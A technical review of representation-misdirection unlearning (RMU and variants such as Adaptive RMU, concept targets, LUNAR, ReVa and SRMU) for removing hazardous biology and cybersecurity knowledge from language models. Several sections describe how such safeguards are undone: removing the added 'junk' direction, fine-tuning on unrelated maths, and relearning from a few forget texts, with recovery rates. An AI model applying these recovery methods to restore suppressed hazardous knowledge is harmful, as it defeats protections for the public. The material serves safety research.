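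Adding a long vector can have a similar effect even if the activations never become identical. Suppose training adds a vector five times as long as the original activation, at a right angle to it, and removes nothing. Normalisation then shrinks the original content to 1/√26, or about 20%, of its usual size (own calculation). The differences between tokens remain, but they are much smaller in the next layer's input.

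### From a constant activation to low confidence

Dang and colleagues argue that RMU makes a model less confident in its next token, and that low confidence leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They assume that unlearning succeeds almost perfectly, so that every token of a forget text has the activation

h = c·u + ε

where ε is a small error with independent, normally distributed entries of variance η. Let g stand for the layers after ℓ, J for the matrix of g's derivatives at c·u, and W for the matrix of output vectors. For small ε, the logits (the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities) are approximately

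W g(c·u) + W J ε.

The logits are therefore normally distributed around W g(c·u), with covariance η W J Jᵀ Wᵀ. Dang and colleagues interpret this variation as randomness in the logits, and hence as low confidence. They also expect a larger c to add randomness, because the variance of c·u is c² times that of u.

The conclusion does not follow from the assumption. The covariance describes how much the logits vary from one forget token to another. Confidence depends on how the model divides probability among possible next words at a single token, and if ε is small, the fixed vector W g(c·u) almost entirely determines that. If this vector gives one word a logit of 20 and the other 31,999 words in the vocabulary a logit of 0, the model assigns that word a probability above 99.99% every time (own calculation). If it gives every word the same logit, the model is as unsure as it can be. Both cases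 satisfy the assumption. The argument about c has a related problem, since u varies between training runs but not between tokens in a trained model.

Geometry can explain the missing step if the target is very long. If c is so large that later layers hardly change the vector's direction, the logits depend on the overlap between u and the output vectors. A vector drawn evenly from all directions is nearly orthogonal to almost all the output vectors, so no word gets a high logit. With 32,000 output vectors of length 1, the most probable word would have a probability of only about 0.1% (own calculation, ignoring the learned weights in the last normalisation). This explanation is less convincing for Zephyr-7B with c = 6.5, because the model's middle and late activations are normally longer than that, so later layers could still turn the vector into a confident prediction.

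If unlearning succeeded completely and all tokens had the same activation, attention's weighted average over them would be the same whatever the weights. The model would then give the same next-token probabilities at every position, so always choosing the most probable token would repeat one token forever (own derivation). The unlearned models come close to this. On a hazardous question, Yi-34B's answer soon turned into repetitions of "A More", and Zephyr-7B wrote "The" followed by many line breaks.

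Training cannot move every activation on the forget texts to the random vector while leaving those on the retain texts unchanged, because an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. If a virology paper and a Wikipedia article both start with "The", the first activation is identical in both, and the retain loss keeps it close to its original value. Activations can move only once the text so far is enough to identify the topic.

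To test their account, Dang and colleagues had Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens in answer to each of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, and recorded the largest logit for each token. After RMU, these values were lower on average and less spread out. The smaller spread is consistent with a nearly constant output. The lower average is only indirect evidence of lower confidence, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. For example, with two possible words, logits of 10 and 9 give the first word a probability of 73%, while logits of 5 and 0 give it 99.3% (own calculations). The entropy of the next-token probabilities would measure confidence directly.

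### Noise sensitivity by layer

How long the target has to be depends on how strongly later layers react to a change. Dang and colleagues measure this as noise sensitivity. They add a noise vector ξ to the average activation ĥ of the forget texts at one layer, and compute

Φ = ‖g(ĥ + ξ) − g(ĥ)‖² / ‖g(ĥ)‖²

where g now stands for the layers between that one and a chosen later layer. In Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, Φ was lower at deeper layers. They infer that RMU needs a longer target when researchers apply it at a deeper layer.

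Part of the decline in Φ may come from its denominator, because activations usually become longer as layers add to the residual stream. If they grow tenfold while the difference caused by the noise stays the same size, Φ falls by a factor of 100 even if no layer suppresses the noise (own calculation). The practical conclusion is the same either way, because a vector of fixed length has less effect when added to a longer activation.

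Dang and colleagues also use a linear approximation to ask which c would make the target least disruptive to later layers. With J now taken at ĥ, and ignoring the small error ε, the answer is

c = (‖Jĥ‖ / ‖Ju‖) cos(Ju, Jĥ).

From this they conclude that the forget activations align more closely with u when c is larger. Their measurements confirm this, as the cosines between the two rose with c until most were close to 1. However, the formula gives the best c for a fixed angle, whereas in RMU the researcher fixes c and training changes the angle. A simpler explanation is that a larger c lengthens the component along u, which then outweighs whatever is left of the original activation. If a remainder of length 5 stays at a right angle to u, the cosine is 0.79 for c = 6.5 and 0.997 for c = 65 (own calculations).

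### Why RMU fails at later layers, and Adaptive RMU

With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. Forget activations at the early layers started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training, while those at the later layers were already longer and hardly changed in length. Dang and colleagues conclude that the forget loss does not converge when activations are longer than c.

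Nothing in the loss itself rules out convergence, since its minimum is at c·u however long the original activation is. The difficulty probably lies in reaching the minimum. Suppose the original activation has length R and is at a right angle to u. The forget loss for that token is then R² + c². Training can remove the c² by adding the same vector, c·u, to every forget token. Removing the R² is harder, because the three trained layers would have to cancel a different activation for each token, much of it written by earlier layers. The share of the loss that the easy step removes is

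c² / (R² + c²).

This share is 80% if the activation is half as long as c·u, but only 1% if it is ten times as long (own derivation). In the second case, adding c·u would turn the activation by just 6 degrees and lengthen it by 0.5%. Activations whose length seems unchanged could therefore still contain the added vector, but the vector would be too short to matter much.

Adaptive RMU makes the target's length proportional to that of the original activation:

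target = β‖h₀(x_f)‖ u.

Dang and colleagues tried β from 2 to 10 and reported results for 5. At β = 5, by the formula above, adding the target vector removes 96% of the forget loss at every layer (own calculation). The frozen model's activation lengths need to be calculated only once, so training takes no more compute than before. Researchers still have to tune β but no longer need to search for a new c at each layer.

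The following results are for Zephyr-7B with the target at layer 7:

| | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

On the 1,273 biology questions, Adaptive RMU's 23.7% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, while RMU's 28.8% is about three standard errors above guessing (own calculations). The improvement on this test is small in practical terms, and it lowers MMLU accuracy by another 1.8 points. The more useful gain is at other layers, 11 to 31, where Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by an average of 15.6 points more than RMU did.

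Even so, the adaptive target does not always work. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology in three other models, by target layer.

| Model | Original | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8% | 35.2% | 26.1% | 27.1% | 31.9% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 27.6% | 26.3% | 31.4% | 45.7% | 66.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2% | 28.2% | 29.3% | 62.8% | 60.8% | 69.9% |

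The target is five times as long as the original activation in every column, so relative length alone does not determine the result. The absolute distance to the target grows with depth, but every run used 500 training steps and the same learning rate, so training at later layers may have stopped before the activations reached the target. A target near the end of the model also has few layers after it to disrupt. Neither reason explains the isolated failures, such as Yi-6B's 63.3% at layer 8, when layers 7 and 9 gave about 26%.

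### The junk vector

If RMU mainly adds a long vector, removing that vector should restore much of the lost ability. In 2024, researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B. On hazardous questions, the unlearned model's activations differed sharply from the original model's from the target layer onward, and were unusually long at that layer. The researchers describe RMU as flooding the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous topics. When they removed the junk component, the model mostly wrote coherent text again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on hazardous biology and 45% on cybersecurity.

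They therefore divide RMU's effect into a shallow part, the junk, and a deeper part that remains after the junk is removed. They suspect that the deeper part comes from neurons that used to help answer hazardous questions. If training has made these neurons output junk instead, removing the junk does not restore what they used to contribute. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a similar result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RMU reduced the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 73.2% to 28.0%, and removing the junk component raised it to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the lost accuracy. Removing random directions instead had no significant effect, as the geometry predicts, because an arbitrary direction contains almost none of the junk. Training with many other directions might have done the same damage, but only removing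 the direction actually used recovers accuracy.

But multiple-choice scores overstate the recovery. When the model also had to explain its answers, only 40% of a sample of the changed answers came with reasoning that supported the correct choice. The rest came with contradictory explanations or unrelated text. Even for questions the unlearned model had answered correctly all along, only 63% of answers had supporting reasoning, so much of the incoherence existed before the junk was removed.

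### Masked or erased?

A model can fail to answer a question because it no longer contains the knowledge or because it cannot use it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) proposes a standard for telling these apart. For a subject X and a relation R, such as a person and "born in", the unlearned model's uncertainty about the answer Y should match that of a model trained without the fact:

H(Y | X, R) after unlearning ≈ H(Y | X, R) without the fact in training

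where H = −Σ P(Y) log P(Y) is the entropy of the possible answers. Matching entropy is not sufficient proof of erasure, since two models can be equally uncertain while favouring different answers. But RMU's repetitive output fails a more basic version of the test. A model that has never read about a virus can still write a sentence about it.

It is less obvious what a model trained without the facts would write. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* expects a well-behaved chat model to refuse or to admit that it does not know. In the example of the florist and the game developer, the model that Shkabrii and colleagues trained without the facts made up the occupations of doctor and military officer. A model trained with their own method, PINT, also gave plausible but false occupations. PINT makes the last layer's activations statistically independent of the tokens that should follow, without requiring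 all the activations to be the same.

Some evidence seems to favour erasure. *The WMDP Benchmark* trained linear probes to read the correct answers from the activations of unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. An automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but failed on the unlearned version after 2,500. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) measured the shortest prompt that would make Zephyr-7B produce a given hazardous text. The RMU version needed longer prompts than the original for biology and cybersecurity, but prompts of similar length for chemistry, which was not in the forget set.

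Yet we would expect the same results if the knowledge were only masked. If hazardous questions all lead to nearly the same activation, a probe cannot tell them apart, even if the weights of later layers still contain the answers. The attack fails for a similar reason. It uses gradients to find helpful changes to the prompt, and Dang and colleagues point out that these gradients are close to zero when the activation hardly depends on the prompt. The attack was also tried on only one question per topic.

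Further training is a better test of whether RMU removes knowledge or hides it. *The WMDP Benchmark* trained an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, and the model's accuracy on hazardous questions recovered. The paper says that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". However, the model could have relearned the facts from those texts. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* ruled this out by training an RMU model on school maths problems, which contain no biology. The model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, recovering 92% of the lost accuracy (own calculation). Its MMLU score fell slightly, so general improvement cannot explain the gain. Most of the knowledge needed for the test must have remained in the weights.

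The same experiments tested whether unlearning leaves knowledge in the model and only makes it refuse to answer. In a variant of RMU designed to be harder to reverse, removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but accuracy on hazardous biology questions did not improve. Whatever blocks the answers in that model is therefore separate from the refusals that random steering can prevent.

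*RepSelect* (2026) treats reversibility as a problem of unlearning in general, not just of random targets, and traces it to overlap between the activations of forget and retain texts. The directions in which forget activations vary most mainly represent common concepts that also occur in harmless text. Unlearning and later training both concentrate their changes in these directions, so later training can easily undo the unlearning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) also treats the problem as general, noting that even methods designed to resist reversal leave the suppressed knowledge in the model's parameters. It proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate parts of the model that developers can remove.

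### Damage to related topics

RMU depends on how well the model can distinguish between kinds of text, because the same weights have to produce useless activations on some texts and normal ones on others. Accuracy drops more on harmless subjects that are closer to the forget set. The table shows accuracy on four MMLU subjects from *The WMDP Benchmark*.

| Subject | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after | Mixtral before | Mixtral after |
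|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57.2% | 22.3% | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| Computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| College biology | 88.9% | 84.0% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| College computer science | 63.0% | 57.0% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

Overall MMLU scores hide these losses because they combine results from 57 subjects. Unlearning topics unrelated to weapons caused similar losses. When Zephyr-7B unlearned international and professional law, its accuracy on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

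Shkabrii and colleagues designed a stricter test in which the forget and retain sets concern the same people. They taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 fictitious people, then had it unlearn the occupations of 256 of them. Even after they tuned the layer and other settings, RMU reduced accuracy on university subjects from 99% to 19% while reducing accuracy on occupations nearly to chance. Another method, PINT, kept accuracy on university subjects at 97%, so the model could forget the occupations without losing the subjects.

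Using a retain set closer to the forget set did not help when Dang and colleagues tried it on Zephyr-7B. They replaced Wikipedia with harmless texts on biology and computing, and Adaptive RMU then had almost no effect at most layers. It brought hazardous biology accuracy close to guessing only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU also fell from 58.1% to about 30%. They attribute this to the overlap in wording between the two sets of texts. If the model cannot separate the sets, the forget loss and the retain loss push the same activations in different directions, and training has to sacrifice one aim for the other.

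Matching retain sets do not always cause this failure. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes an entry in a competition on unlearning documents that OLMo models had memorised. The entry used the competition's retain set instead of Wikipedia, and RMU remained effective. Individual documents may be easier for a model to distinguish than two halves of the same scientific field.

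Imperfect recognition can also disrupt the answer to a harmless question that contains a word from the forget set. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single such word can make unlearned models misbehave, even when nobody intended an attack. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger trained into a model, and proposes adding random noise during training as a defence. The comparison fits the junk account well, because if training has made certain neurons write junk when they detect a forget-set word, the harmless words around it may not stop them.

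Unlearning also causes smaller changes on unrelated questions. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning leaves persistent traces in a model's answers and activations. Classifiers could recognise an unlearned model from these traces, even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten topic, and the activations just before the output gave the clearest signal. RMU's retain loss penalises changes at only one layer and on one kind of text, so the rest of the model's behaviour can still change.

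## What changes when the unlearning target has a meaning

Training a model to push its activations toward a long random vector is enough to make it fail questions on an unwanted topic. In a 2026 paper, Dang and colleagues tested whether the target's direction affects anything else. They trained some models to push activations toward concept vectors for properties such as refusal, truthfulness and sentiment, and others toward random vectors. On Llama-3-8B, both kinds of target cut hazardous knowledge by similar amounts, but the refusal target also made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test.

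### Training with a concept vector

The paper uses two methods, which keep RMU's retain loss and change its forget target. Let w be a concept vector of length 1, and let h and h₀ again be the activations in the model under training and in its frozen copy. Representational Addition minimises

L = E‖h(x_f) − (h₀(x_f) + c·w)‖² + α E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

and Representational Ablation replaces the forget target with

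h₀(x_f) − c(h₀(x_f)·w)w.

Both targets contain the original activation, unlike RMU's target. Addition shifts every forget text's activation by the same vector, so the differences between texts remain in the target.

To find w, the researchers collect two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, train a logistic regression probe to tell their activations apart, and rescale the probe's weights to length 1. For refusal, the two sets are harmful and harmless instructions. For a task such as naming capitals, one set uses an uninformative prompt ("Text: Japan", then "Label:") and the other replaces "Label:" with "Capital:".

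The main experiments use Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, with Llama-3-8B for refusal and Qwen2.5-7B for maths. The activations are MLP outputs at layer 7, averaged over the tokens of a text. Training lasts 500 steps and covers hazardous biology and cybersecurity together, with Wikipedia as the retain set. The retain weight α is 1,200 for addition and 20 for ablation, except in some of the Qwen runs. The value of c comes from a search over a range.

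The table compares random and concept targets for Representational Addition. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | What the test measures | Original | Random target | Concept target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless instructions refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | Harmless instructions refused | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Negative film reviews labelled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
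| Zephyr-7B | Texts containing Japanese | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Zephyr-7B | Texts containing Vietnamese | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Zephyr-7B | Truthfulness (multiple choice) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Truthfulness (multiple choice) | 42.6 | 42.9 | 49.9 |

In Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 58.7% to 34.0% with the random target and 31.8% with the refusal target. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 62.7% and 62.5% respectively. One of the two models had also stopped following ordinary instructions, but these scores don't show it.

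The refusal score counts answers that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I do not". A broken answer without such phrases would count as compliance, so the 4.8% shows that the random target didn't cause refusals, but not that the answers were otherwise normal.

Reversing a concept vector reversed its effect. The vector toward positive sentiment made Zephyr mislabel negative reviews, and the reversed vector raised the share of positive reviews labelled negative from 4.3% to 26.5%. General damage to the model would not depend on the vector's sign in this way.

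The quality of the concept vector also affects the results, though less clearly than the paper suggests. Under addition, a logistic regression probe with 71% accuracy raised Zephyr's truthfulness score by 7.3 points, while a clustering method with 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing, raised it by only 0.7. But under ablation, the clustering vector lowered the score by 11.1 points, compared with 7.1 for the most accurate probe. Ablation with the clustering vector also lowered the MMLU score from 58.4% to 45.3%, so much of the drop in truthfulness may be due to general damage to the model.

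### Why the random vector has to stay fixed

Representational Addition lowered Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.4% to 26.5% when it used the same random vector throughout training. When it used a new random vector at every step, accuracy was 53.1%. The cosine between activations on these questions before and after training was 0.11 with the fixed vector and 0.98 with the changing one.

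Dang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates, but a short derivation shows that the average of the vectors matters more than the angles between them. For one forget text, the expected loss over random draws of u is

E‖h − h₀ − c·u‖² = ‖h − h₀‖² − 2c(h − h₀)·E[u] + c².

If u is equally likely to point in any direction, E[u] is zero and the middle term disappears. The loss is then smallest at h = h₀, so the best response to a constantly changing target is to leave the activation unchanged (own derivation).

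The result also implies that the vectors were almost certainly centred on zero (own derivation), though the paper does not specify how the researchers drew them for this method. RMU's vectors, with entries between 0 and 1, average to a vector of length 0.87 in the all-ones direction. Redrawing such vectors at every step would still push activations by about 0.87c in that direction, so unlearning should mostly have succeeded, but it failed. If the vectors were centred on zero, Proposition 1, the near-orthogonality guarantee, would apply to them, at least approximately.

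The cosine of 0.11 also means that the learned push is large, even though the target keeps the original activation. If the added vector is at a right angle to the original MLP output and training reaches the target, the vector must be about nine times as long as that output (own calculation). The push is smaller relative to the whole residual stream if the stream is longer than the MLP output.

### Side effects of random targets

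The paper describes the effects of random targets on truthfulness and refusal as marginal, and reports "no significant changes" on the short language and knowledge tasks. Its own results include several large changes:

| Model | What the test measures | Original | Random target | Concept target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Positive reviews labelled correctly | 89.8 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Stereotyped answers | 60.8 | 46.8 | 36.6 |
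| Mistral-7B | Antonyms named correctly | 1.2 | 14.6 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Antonyms named correctly | 6.1 | 14.6 | 39.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Capitals named correctly | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |

On positive reviews, the random target made 93.2% of Mistral's answers invalid, meaning neither "positive" nor "negative". Of the valid answers, 90% were correct, the same as before unlearning (own calculation). The random target therefore prevented the model from answering in the required form but did not noticeably change how it classified the reviews. With the target toward negative sentiment, only 1.2% of answers were invalid, but the model mislabeled 62.8% of the reviews.

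On negative reviews, with the same prompt, only 0.5% of Mistral's answers were invalid after training toward a random target. The two random-target results seem to come from separately trained models, because the models' MMLU scores differ (51.3% and 55.9%). Both models had lost about the same amount of hazardous knowledge. One random target left Mistral's ability to classify reviews almost intact while the other destroyed it, so a single random target can be a misleading control.

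The random target also accounts for much of the apparent reduction in bias in Mistral. In the bias test, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or an unrelated word. The concept target lowered Mistral's share of stereotyped answers by 24.2 percentage points, and the random target lowered it by 14.0, or 58% as much (own calculation). After training toward the random target, Mistral chose stereotyped words 46.8% of the time and anti-stereotyped words 46.3%, so it no longer had a clear preference. After training toward the concept target, it preferred anti-stereotyped words, choosing them 53.5% of the time and stereotyped words 36.6%. In Zephyr, the random target hardly changed either share.

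Mistral's gain in antonyms and Zephyr's loss in capitals look too large to be chance. The published percentages fit test sets of 82 antonyms and 142 capitals. On that basis, Mistral went from 1 correct antonym to 12 (p ≈ 0.002), and Zephyr went from 35 correct capitals to 16 (p ≈ 0.003). Zephyr's gain in antonyms, from 5 to 12, could be chance (p ≈ 0.12, own calculations).

Unlearning in general does not explain the rise in antonyms, since targets for the other three tasks left Mistral at 1.2%. But general disturbance may explain Zephyr's drop in accuracy on capitals. The targets for antonyms, past tenses and people's languages also lowered that accuracy, to between 0.7% and 8.4%, although the paper describes unrelated tasks as unaffected by concept targets. The random target lowered it less than any of these did.

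Results from a model trained to unlearn books from the MUSE benchmark are another reason for caution about scores that compare answers by word overlap. On open-ended questions about common misconceptions, a random target raised one such score from 27.0 to 37.3, while the truthfulness target raised it to 38.0. On the multiple-choice version, the random target raised the score by 1.7 points and the truthfulness target by 7.0. The open-ended measure is noisy even for meaningful targets. When the researchers estimated the truthfulness vector from five different amounts of data, the change in another word-overlap score for Zephyr ranged from −5.3 to +8.9 points.

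Dang and colleagues report averages over five runs only for truthfulness. The refusal result appears to rest on one random target per model, and neither target had a strong effect. Even if the two models are interchangeable, up to 78% of random targets could still have a strong effect (own calculation, 95% confidence). Near-orthogonality makes a share that high implausible for refusal, but not for failures to follow a required answer format, which many kinds of disturbance could cause.

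### Ablation with unequal pushes

In the ablation experiments, random and concept targets differ in length as well as direction, because the push is proportional to the activation's component along the vector. At c = 60, the value used for Llama's refusal vector, a random vector typically moves the activation by 0.94 times the activation's length. If the activations for harmful requests have a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal vector, the same c moves them by six times their length (own calculations).

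This complicates the result that ablating the refusal vector cut Llama's refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%, while ablating a random vector left them at 98.1%. The direction probably matters, since Arditi and colleagues removed refusals by exact projection, with no overshoot. But the random control did not test an equally long push in another direction.

The paper expects random ablation to unlearn little, but in Zephyr it became more effective as c grew:

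| c | Typical push relative to the activation's length | Accuracy on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 | 52.1% |
| 50 | 0.78 | 50.2% |
| 68 | 1.06 | 47.9% |
| 120 | 1.88 | 37.7% |

I calculated the middle column and assumed that each random run in the table used the same c as the concept run beside it. The steady trend suggests that random ablation fails at small c because the push is short. At layer 30, with c = 3,200, a random vector lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to 25.7%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.4% to 30.9%. By my calculation, the typical push there would be 50 times the activation's length.

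### Does the retain loss keep side effects small?

Random targets might seem harmless only because the retain loss protects the rest of the model's behaviour. With α = 1,200, training strongly penalises any effect of the push on the model's activations for Wikipedia text. If this protection extended to everything outside the forget set, no target direction could have large side effects.

The refusal experiment rules that out. The refusal target changed Llama-3-8B's answers to all of the harmless instructions, even though they were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. The push must therefore have affected the model's activations on these instructions, or at least on the text it wrote in reply. Wikipedia articles are a poor substitute for chat instructions, so the retain loss can leave chat behaviour unprotected while general knowledge stays intact.

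The retain loss still matters because it makes unlearning selective. When the researchers added the truthfulness vector during inference, without any training, truthfulness rose, but hazardous and general knowledge either both survived or both declined. This is because the vector was applied to all text, not just biology papers.

The retain loss and the model's ability to recognise the forbidden topics probably limit how much of the push leaks into other text, and the direction probably determines what the leak does. A small leak along the refusal vector may be enough to cause refusals, while a leak of the same size in a random direction may stay within the activation plateau. If so, random targets have small side effects partly because the leak is small, and a larger leak could be harmful in any direction.

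The experiments on Qwen2.5-7B come closest to testing this, because the retain weight for its addition runs was only 1. Training toward a random target lowered accuracy on school maths from 10.1% to 6.8% and on MMLU from 71.8% to 69.0%. But accuracy on hazardous questions fell only from 64.4% to 58.8%, so the model may not have learned much of the push. The targets built from worked examples and step-by-step prompts had larger effects on all three scores. The target built from five worked examples raised maths accuracy to 47.2%, and lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to 41.6% and on MMLU by 13.1 points.

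A direct test would measure how far each trained model's activations move along its target on harmless instructions. If the random and refusal targets cause equal shifts, direction alone explains the difference in refusals. If the random target causes a smaller shift, part of the difference comes from how much training spreads the push to harmless instructions. Repeating the test with several random vectors and retain weights would separate the effect of direction from the effect of this spread.

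### Recovering the knowledge

A meaningful target doesn't make unlearning more thorough. Dang and colleagues estimated the average difference between the unlearned and original activations, then removed that direction from the unlearned model. This restored Zephyr's accuracy on hazardous biology to between 62.5% and 63.8%, compared with 63.9% before unlearning, whether the target was random or represented truthfulness, sentiment or refusal.

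For the random target, the attack recovers 97% of the lost accuracy (own calculation), compared with about 71% in a similar experiment on Zephyr after RMU. The difference makes sense if the attack mainly removes the added vector. Adding a vector leaves the original activation in the sum, but RMU trains the model to replace that activation, so removing the random vector recovers less.

Further training on just five texts from the biology forget set gave more varied results. Accuracy rose to 59.0% after a random target, 44.8% after the refusal target and 29.1% after the sentiment target, but remained at 25.3% after the truthfulness target. MMLU also fell from 54.9% to 47.4% in that last model, so its low accuracy may reflect damage from the extra training rather than resistance to relearning. With more texts, all the models recovered the knowledge. The researchers accept that their methods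 may only mask it, and warn that someone could use them to suppress a model's safety behaviour.

### Teaching a model to say that it cannot answer

Concept targets could also replace RMU's nonsense with a useful response. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, redirect activations toward a state in which the model already declines to answer. Their unlearning vector is

r = (average activation on reference prompts) − (average activation on forget texts).

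The reference prompts are either harmful requests or questions about invented things, such as the capital of a nonexistent country. The target for each forget text is its original activation plus r. *TULIP* (2026) writes this more generally as h₀ + c·r, where c is an adjustable coefficient. With c = 1, the forget texts have the same average activation as the reference prompts, and the differences among the forget texts don't change (own derivation).

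Shen and colleagues choose the layer at which the model most clearly expresses its inability to answer, without citing irrelevant reasons such as danger. They train only the last weight matrix of that layer's MLP. This matrix acts linearly on its input, so finding the best weights is an ordinary regression problem with an exact solution, though they use gradient descent.

They tested the method on invented facts that models had learned from additional training. One score combines word overlap with the correct answers on forget questions (F) and retain questions (R), both between 0 and 1:

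100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²).

For Llama-2-7B and a set of fictitious contracts, LUNAR scored 7.8 and the best competing method scored 22.8 (lower is better). A model trained without the forgotten contracts scored 34.1, because it made up plausible dates and names that partly overlapped with the true ones. By this measure, declining to answer counts as better forgetting than never having seen the facts. A user may want the model to decline, but that is a different goal from making it behave as if it had never seen the facts.

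The experiment does not compare the method with RMU or with a random target of the same length, so it cannot show how much of the forgetting depends on the direction. A purely random vector would be an incomplete control, because r contains the negative of the average forget activation. Some of the effect could come from subtracting what the forget texts have in common, as in the early experiments on sensitive directions. Replacing the reference prompts with unrelated ordinary text would keep this subtraction but remove the target's meaning.

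Shen and colleagues tried to undo LUNAR by subtracting r from the unlearned activations, but the attempt failed. Word overlap with the forgotten answers was zero in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and 0.16 in Qwen2-7B. The researchers suggest that training never reaches the target exactly, so subtracting r does not recover the original activation. An attack based on the measured difference between the original and unlearned models, like the one that succeeded against Representational Addition, would be a harder test.

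In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) introduce ReVa, a method that further trains an RMU model toward c·r, where r now represents refusal. To obtain r, they give the RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has, along with an instruction to admit uncertainty, and average the activations just before the answer. The table shows how often Zephyr-7B declined questions on hazardous biology, and how often it still declined when asked whether it was really sure that it did not know.

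| | Declined at first | Still declined after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training on "I don't know" answers | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

The random target alone removes the answers but doesn't teach the model to say that it doesn't know them. ReVa taught the model to decline about as often as direct training on refusals did, and the refusals were more stable. Its refusal rate still fell from 64.0% to 25.5% with five rounds of rephrased questions.

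Unlike the refusal targets of Dang and colleagues, ReVa did not make the model refuse questions in general. After ReVa, the model answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,591 before, though it followed answer instructions 94.6% of the time, down from 99.0%.

ReVa failed without RMU. When Gu and colleagues applied it directly to the original model at layer 18, accuracy on hazardous biology stayed at 64.7% and refusals rose only from 1.9% to 2.4%. Different settings may explain why a refusal target both removed knowledge and caused refusals in the other experiments. Those used layer 7, 500 training steps and c = 18 or 24, while ReVa used later layers, at most 150 steps and c = 0.8. If r has length 1, a target of length 0.8 is far shorter than Zephyr's normal activations at that depth, and short targets also made RMU fail at later layers.

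The order of training may also matter because RMU has already made the activations on forbidden topics much more alike, so a single learned shift can then move most of them toward the refusal state. Comparing ReVa with an equally long second round of training toward a random vector would show whether the refusals also depend on the direction of r.

### Selecting coordinates instead of a concept

The random signs in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* have no meaning of their own, but its method, SRMU, gives each coordinate a different weight. The target is

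c · V ⊙ I

where V holds the signs, ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, and I is a map of weights between 0 and 1. In the best version, a coordinate gets a large weight if it is much more active on forget texts than on retain texts. The target therefore contains information about which coordinates to change, but not about which way to change them.

The weights seem to help most when the two kinds of text are similar. With harmless biology and computing texts as the retain set, SRMU lowered Zephyr's average accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.7% to 37.7%, while RMU lowered it to 44.8%, with similar MMLU scores. With Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU's advantage was only about one point.

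The paper also tests other versions of the target, which bears on whether RMU's positive-valued vectors behave differently from centred ones:

| Target | MMLU | Hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.5% | 54.8% |
| Zero vector | 58.4% | 53.9% |
| Random signs, weighted (SRMU) | 57.1% | 27.2% |
| Random values from 0 to 1, weighted | 56.7% | 27.6% |
| Random signs, unweighted | 51.7% | 25.0% |
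| All coordinates +1 | 28.8% | 24.3% |
| All coordinates −1 | 24.8% | 25.6% |

Random signs and random positive values gave results that differed by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. This undercuts the claim that discrete signs provide better control. It also suggests that the direction shared by all positive-valued targets has little effect on ordinary RMU's results on these two exams, though it could still affect behaviour they do not measure.

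The zero vector would also give every forget token the same activation if training succeeded, but it produced almost no forgetting. This is probably because training cannot lower the loss by adding one long vector to the activations of all forget texts, as it can in RMU. The unweighted version also suggests that length matters. The weights only shrink coordinates, so removing them makes the target longer, and the model lost more of both its hazardous and its general knowledge.

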